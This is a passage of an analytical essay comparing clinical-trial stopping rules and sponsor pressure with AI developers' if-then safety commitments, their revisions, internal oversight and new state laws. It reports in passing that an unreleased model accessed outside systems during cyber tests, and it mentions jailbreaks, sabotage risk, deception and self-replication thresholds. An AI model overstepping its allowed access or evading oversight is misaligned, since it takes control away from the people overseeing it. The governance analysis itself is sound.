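A sponsor can weaken a fixed-count rule most before the trial starts. If it persuades regulators to accept a DLT definition that excludes a quarter of the reactions that should count, the effect is the same as if doctors missed a quarter of DLTs in every cohort. But regulators and ethics committees see the definition before anyone is at risk.

Once the trial is under way, openly ignoring the toxicity count is risky for the sponsor, because any inspector can spot it. Getting a doctor to attribute a single reaction to the patient's cancer is safer and may be enough to avoid triggering the stopping rule. It leaves a trace only if somebody recorded a different judgment earlier, which is another reason to record attributions promptly.

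#### Statistical models

A model depends on the same toxicity reports, but one disputed event may affect it less. Suppose that in the imaginary antibody trial none of three patients had a DLT at 1 mg/kg and two of six did at 3 mg/kg. The 3+3 design would stop escalation, but if the committee reclassified one of the two DLTs, it would allow 5 mg/kg. The continual reassessment method (CRM) with equal starting weights would keep the trial at 3 mg/kg with either one or two DLTs, and would recommend 5 mg/kg only if the committee reclassified both.

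That advantage depends on the starting weights. If the sponsor had secured the optimistic weights described earlier, reclassifying one DLT would make the plain CRM recommend 5 mg/kg. Overdose control would still bar the dose, but the sponsor can also influence how strict that control is.

A sponsor's statistician could also run the model several times with slightly different settings and show the committee only the most convenient output. To prevent this, the protocol can fix the program and its settings in advance, and the statistician can list the model's next recommendation for each possible result before the results arrive. With those precautions, a model resists pressure during the trial about as well as a counting rule does, although fewer people can check it.

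#### Free judgment

If the committee may choose any dose, the sponsor can push for a higher one without altering a record or breaking a rule. It can invite agreeable experts, dwell on the consequences of delay, or remind members that patients on low doses aren't benefiting. Members may sincerely come to believe that the increase is reasonable. An inspector reading the minutes will find a decision the protocol allowed and a medical-sounding reason for it.

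Committees can also weaken each member's sense of responsibility. Wilson writes that his team made decisions in full-team meetings, which was transparent and drew on many kinds of expertise. In hindsight, he thinks this may have reduced individual accountability and affected some decisions, such as when to tell the FDA about new monkey data. A safety review committee could have the same problem, especially if its minutes record only the collective conclusion.

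#### The caution-only override

Under a caution-only override, a sponsor that wants an unjustified increase has to get past the rule and also ensure that nobody with the power to object does so. Suppose, for illustration, that a sponsor can get around the rule in 20% of cases and that the doctor gives way in 30%. If the two failures are unrelated, an unjustified increase goes ahead in 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.3). If the committee could override the rule in either direction, the rule would not protect against a committee that had given way.

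The two failures are often related. The doctor who decides whether the drug caused a reaction may also be the one who can veto the next dose, and if she has convinced herself that it didn't, she has no reason to use the veto. In the worst case, she gives in every time the sponsor evades the rule, and the figure rises from 6% back to 20%. The veto therefore helps most when someone other than the treating doctor holds it.

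The veto's other weakness is that if a doctor has doubts but doesn't voice them, the trial record looks the same as if she had none. Protocols could require everyone with a veto to sign a statement before each dose increase, confirming that they have seen the data and don't object. This wouldn't make doctors more willing to object, but it would record who agreed to each increase.

On this reasoning, a caution-only override combined with a fixed count or a locked model gives the best protection against pressure to raise the dose. The choice between a count and a model is closer, because more people can check a count, but a well-designed model is less likely to change its recommendation over one disputed event. A committee that is free to go above the rule offers the weakest protection, since a sponsor can get the dose raised just by pressuring its members. All four approaches still depend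 on honest reporting from the sites, and inspectors have found trials that continued past a stopping criterion because the committee's data were incomplete.

### Pressure to stop early

A sponsor may also want to end a trial for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of money or a more promising drug. None of the four approaches prevents this, because they limit when a trial may continue but don't require anyone to continue it, and a rule that forced a sponsor to keep dosing people would be worse.

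A company that has lost interest in a drug can even use a caution-only override to hide that fact, by holding the dose for "safety" and then closing the trial. Participants will have taken risks for little useful knowledge, and other researchers may wrongly conclude that the drug was too toxic.

Early stopping can also make a drug look safer than it is. Lundh and colleagues warn that a sponsor that can see accumulating results and end a trial could cause the drug's benefits to be overestimated and its harms underestimated. If a sponsor stopped a dose-escalation trial after one cohort that by chance had no serious toxicity, it could report no serious toxicity at a dose that exceeds the toxicity limit used in many trials.

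Disclosure is the best available safeguard. The protocol can require the sponsor to state whether it stopped the trial for safety or business reasons, and to publish the results in either case. The committee's minutes would then help outsiders judge whether the stated reason was true.

### The case for an independent doctor with a veto

Some people would trust a doctor more than any rule. The sponsor usually writes the protocol, so it can draft a rule that is unlikely to stop the trial. It has no such control over the opinion of an experienced doctor with no stake in the drug, who can also respond to events that nobody considered when writing the rule.

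The Gelsinger case offers some support for this view. The protocol required an ammonia level below 70 micromoles but, according to Wilson, didn't specify when. Gelsinger's level was acceptable when he joined the trial, three months before the infusion. It was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The team treated him anyway because its clinicians thought such fluctuations were normal in this disease. An independent doctor could have refused without having to settle what the protocol meant. Nobody has shown that the ammonia level contributed to his death, but it was a reasonable ground for caution.

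A stopping rule also needs someone to enforce it. Wilson's team had one of the strictest rules possible and didn't follow it. A doctor who had no ties to the team and could block the next infusion might have made the team stop.

But the doctor's independence is hard to secure. Someone has to appoint and pay her, and if the sponsor does, she may hope for more work. The panel that reviewed Wilson's institute saw a similar problem with its ethics advice. *Report of Independent Panel* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2000) called it unwise for bioethicists involved in decisions to report to the institute's director or to an investigator. It also noted that the institute had handed the monitoring of its trials to an outside company.

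Even an independent doctor relies on what the sponsor shows her, and without a rule to support her veto, she has to defend it every time the sponsor argues for a higher dose. If she had a 90% chance of refusing each time the sponsor pressed for an unjustified increase, she would have only a 59% chance of refusing five times in a row. With a rule, she can tell the sponsor that the protocol forbids the dose, which is easier than defending her own opinion to a room full of colleagues.

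Giving more people a veto also means that more justified dose increases get blocked. If three people each independently blocked 10% of justified increases, about 27% would be blocked overall. A trial probably needs one or two well-chosen people with a veto, appointed by someone other than the sponsor, such as the hospital or the ethics committee.

The argument for an independent doctor is therefore a good reason to add one to a trial with a stopping rule, but a weaker reason to replace the rule. Researchers could test how much each helps to resist sponsor pressure.

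An experiment with realistic trial files could test which approach resists sponsor pressure better. Researchers would recruit people who serve on safety review committees and randomly assign them to use a fixed count, a locked model, free judgment, a caution-only override or an independent doctor's veto without a rule. Half of the groups would also learn that the sponsor had booked the next cohort and was running short of money. Because the files would come from simulated drugs, the researchers would know which dose increases were too dangerous. They could count the dangerous increases each method allowed and the safe ones it blocked. To reliably detect a fall in dangerous increases from 30% to 15%, they would need about 120 independent decisions per method.

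People may behave differently when real money and real patients are involved, so a second study should use actual trials. A regulator or a network of hospitals could randomly assign some trials to add an independent doctor with a veto, while all the trials kept their usual stopping rules. Assessors who didn't know which trials had the extra doctor would judge each dose increase from the patients' original records. Such a study couldn't ethically include a group with no stopping rule, so only the experiment with simulated drugs could test the doctor's veto on its own.

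## If-then commitments in AI developers' safety policies

Companies that build the advanced AI models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have written rules that resemble a trial's stopping rules. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, called a capability threshold, it will have specified safeguards in place or stop work. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, count 11 other companies that have followed.

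The developer is in much the same position as a sponsor. It writes the policy, pays for the tests and loses money if the work stops.

### One commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He was concerned that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them. A model reaches his threshold if its guidance could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making a catastrophically damaging weapon.

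Nobody can test for this directly, because that would mean asking novices to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers can instead give volunteers comparable laboratory work with a harmless germ. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model in a chat window, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 only checked how well a model answered questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on such questions would probably be a poor adviser, but one that does well may still be far from the threshold. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests show that the threshold is near.

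He asks for two safeguards. The first must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, including through a "jailbreak", wording that gets a model to break its rules. The second must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, since anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse.

A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once the tests show warning signs.

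Each part has a counterpart in a dose-escalation trial:

| Drug trial | AI developer's policy |
|---|---|
| Definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) | Capability threshold |
| Recording a reaction and attributing it to the drug | Testing a model and judging whether it has reached the threshold |
| Holding or lowering the dose | Adding safeguards, or pausing until they are ready |
| Safety review committee | Internal safety group and senior executives |
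| Substantial amendment | Revision of the policy |

The match is weakest in the last row. A sponsor needs approval from regulators and an ethics committee to change its stopping rule, but a developer can revise a voluntary policy by itself.

### What the developers promise now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the first category, Anthropic promises to keep at least its current AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, checks on users who are exempt from the screening, and measures against theft of the models' weights.

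At the higher thresholds, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for all developers. If a model could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic would carry out ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and publish a report for outside review. It recommends that every developer at that point also make a strong argument that nobody, including top-tier states, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally.

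Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model is at the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is at the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do all the laboratory engineering without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, the framework requires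 safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and can recommend changes to the framework. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice on safeguards, and a board committee oversees these decisions. By August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

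Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, listed "Critical Capability Levels" and a set of safeguards, and let the company match safeguards to levels case by case. If a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The option not to pause makes the commitment looser than Karnofsky's example. The company has since revised the framework.

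### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until security was adequate. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

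Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February 2026.

| Promise in May 2025 | After version 3 |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse by people with basic training | Kept |
| No training or release of models past a threshold without the required safeguards | Dropped as a general promise |
| Withdrawal of a model, or deletion of its weights, as a last resort | Dropped |
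| Security against theft by states at the highest thresholds | Softened to a recommendation for the industry |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped, along with that threshold |
| Board approval of policy changes | Kept |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is also when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

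In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so, but it did not commit to pausing in those cases.

Version 3 also introduced new duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its released models and some internal ones. It must also publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and grade itself against them. A risk report needs outside review only if it covers a model that has passed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

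#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests had proved much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching a threshold did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

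Another argument in the policy itself is that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which bears directly on sponsor pressure. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very expensive upgrade or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite, gave this as one reason for changing the policy. A doctor who knows that one more DLT will end the escalation has the same kind of incentive not to attribute a patient's fever to the drug.

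#### The critics' reasons

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Elster used the same image for self-binding, but Ulysses' sailors had orders not to untie him, whereas Anthropic's board could loosen the company's commitments whenever it chose.

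Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding transparency, and that Anthropic still largely grades its own work. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

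The impossibility argument is strong for security against states, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the written case that risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job were acceptable. The company could have written that alone. Its risk reports may contain much of the same analysis, but the old policy required Anthropic to make the case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, while in a risk report it can describe a high risk and explain why it is continuing anyway.

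### When a rival goes first

Anthropic's earlier promises always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it back to the first version of its safety policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, and by May 2025 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

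OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Its earlier framework had barred it from releasing any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements only after it rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

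These clauses have no good equivalent in drug trials. If one company overdoses its volunteers, that gives other sponsors no reason to do the same. But if a rival's model already gives anyone useful advice on making a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less danger than the first did. A developer that stops alone may therefore bear all the disadvantages of stopping and prevent little harm.

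A developer under pressure would still want to believe this argument. It has to estimate how dangerous a competitor's model is and how good the competitor's safeguards are, often with little information, and it would be convenient to conclude that the competitor is worse. Even if every company met OpenAI's last condition, safeguards across the industry could fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

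Anthropic's current policy has one useful check on this reasoning. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. For other risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only have to inform the board and the trust.

The companies say voluntary promises can't solve the problem. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

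### Whether developers have followed their rules

#### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that any model had reached the weapons threshold. Its policy at the time required the company to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. Some cancer trials use a similar convention, under which a listed event counts as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) unless doctors can rule out the drug as the cause.

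Anthropic writes that it developed better filters for dangerous content to comply with its if-then commitment. This is the best evidence that such a commitment can change what a company does. But Anthropic also describes the burden of complying as reasonable, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have obeyed a rule that stopped its work.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Dose-escalation trials avoid this problem by making the next cohort wait for the current cohort's results.

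In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the new safeguards had to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and any other sophisticated insider. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing the model through a jailbreak, not theft by a few employees. That is plausible, and Anthropic published the change, whereas the gene therapy team in Pennsylvania did not send its revised stopping rule to the FDA. But in both cases, the party bound by the rule decided alone whether to relax it.

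#### A threshold that became hard to rule out

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3 of its safety policy removed the threshold.

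A complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks, so the test result probably didn't prompt it. The order of events still shows why it matters who approves a revision. If a sponsor deleted a DLT definition soon after struggling to tell whether a patient met it, regulators would want to know why before the next dose.

#### Lapses in the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified tests of a model's ability to work alone without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to catch a dangerous model well before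 it reached the threshold.

Anthropic judged the risk from all of these to be minimal. The missing techniques matter most for the comparison with trials, because leaving them out of a test makes a model look less capable than it is, just as leaving adverse events out of a trial's records makes a drug look safer than it is.

The company responded partly by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work, and replaced the numerical safety margin with informal estimates. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, which outsiders could hardly have found.

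#### OpenAI's paused training run

In August 2026 eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which software rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. According to the article's headline, the company's models were reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

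The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Pausing the largest run was costly, but narrower than that wording suggests. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the pause. A drug sponsor that met a stopping rule might likewise suspend dosing and draft an amendment, but it would need outside approval to resume under the new terms.

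Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, describes an earlier precaution, OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to plan as though new models could pose a High risk, much as Anthropic had done with its weapons threshold.

### Who can say no

In a drug trial, the people who can stop dosing have different employers. At an AI developer, most of them work for the company.

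These roles overlap closely at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves development and release decisions with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has added protections that let staff report violations anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. An outside firm also reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

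In April 2026, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Since July, however, fewer employees have been able to check the full evidence. Anthropic must now share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance, and the rest of those staff receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic attributes the change to the growing sensitivity of the information and the company's size.

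Anthropic promises that the outside reviewers' copy of a risk report will omit only what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it can publish any concern that doesn't reveal confidential information.

Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can publicly point out weak evidence but can't block a release. In this they resemble an independent data monitoring committee, which normally only advises. Their comments may also come too late to affect a decision, because Anthropic gives them 30 days and doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and the trust review the report.

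### What three state laws make binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

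New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

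None of these duties specifies a capability at which a developer must stop. California asks each company to describe its own thresholds and then holds the company to them. This resembles a system in which trial sponsors write their own stopping rules and must follow them, but can change them by publishing a reason. A company can therefore revise its thresholds fairly easily if it does so openly, but takes a risk if it departs from them in secret.

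The legally binding text may also differ from the better-known voluntary one. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), covering California's law and the European Union's AI Act. It notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy while complying with its legally required document.

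Audits could still make a difference, because most of what outsiders know about how companies applied these policies comes from the companies themselves. An auditor with access to the test records could check whether the published results were complete.

### Fixed thresholds or discretion

Developers have good reasons to dislike fixed thresholds. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and it changed the threshold to trigger more tests instead. Biology questions that once separated weak models from dangerous ones stopped doing so when almost every new model could answer them. A set of thresholds can also leave out a danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets them only for weapons, cyberattacks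 and self-improvement, and treats deception as an area for further research, so a model would not cross a threshold by deceiving its developers.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a lasting definition. In May 2025 Anthropic based its higher research threshold on "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. A model would reach the threshold if it led to two years' growth in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

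Anthropic redefined the threshold in February, April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold would be reached if a model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubled and automated research was a plausible cause. If progress is normally ninefold a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold (9 × 9) a year. Anthropic would compare the new pace with both the pace it expected and the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much to research.

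The July version also settles a difficult case in the company's favour. Suppose progress would have slowed to a quarter of its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual pace. AI would have made research four times as fast, but the doubling test would not be met because the overall pace had not risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. The argument is fair, but the clarification would also be useful to a company whose models were already speeding up its research a great deal.

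Discretion would avoid these problems if the people exercising it had no stake in the outcome, but the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. This conflict of interest is worse when a test can't show whether a model has passed a threshold, because almost any decision then has a defensible technical justification, and outsiders can't tell whether the company made it for safety or commercial reasons.

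A rigid rule can also distort the evidence. Anthropic found that a burdensome consequence gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Investigators face the same problem when they decide whether an event is a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). In trials, it is better to have someone else judge the event than to remove the consequence, because removing it also removes the protection. An AI developer could ask an outside evaluator to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, before anyone had worked out how burdensome the consequence would be.

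Thresholds need regular revision as they age, but developers could time revisions the way trial sponsors time exemptions, which they must propose before they know which ones they will need. A developer could apply each new definition only to models it hasn't begun to test, and judge the current model by the old definition. If the old definition was plainly wrong, the developer could ask an outside body for an exception and publish the body's answer. This would cause some delay when a threshold was out of date, but the developer could no longer change the definition after seeing the result.
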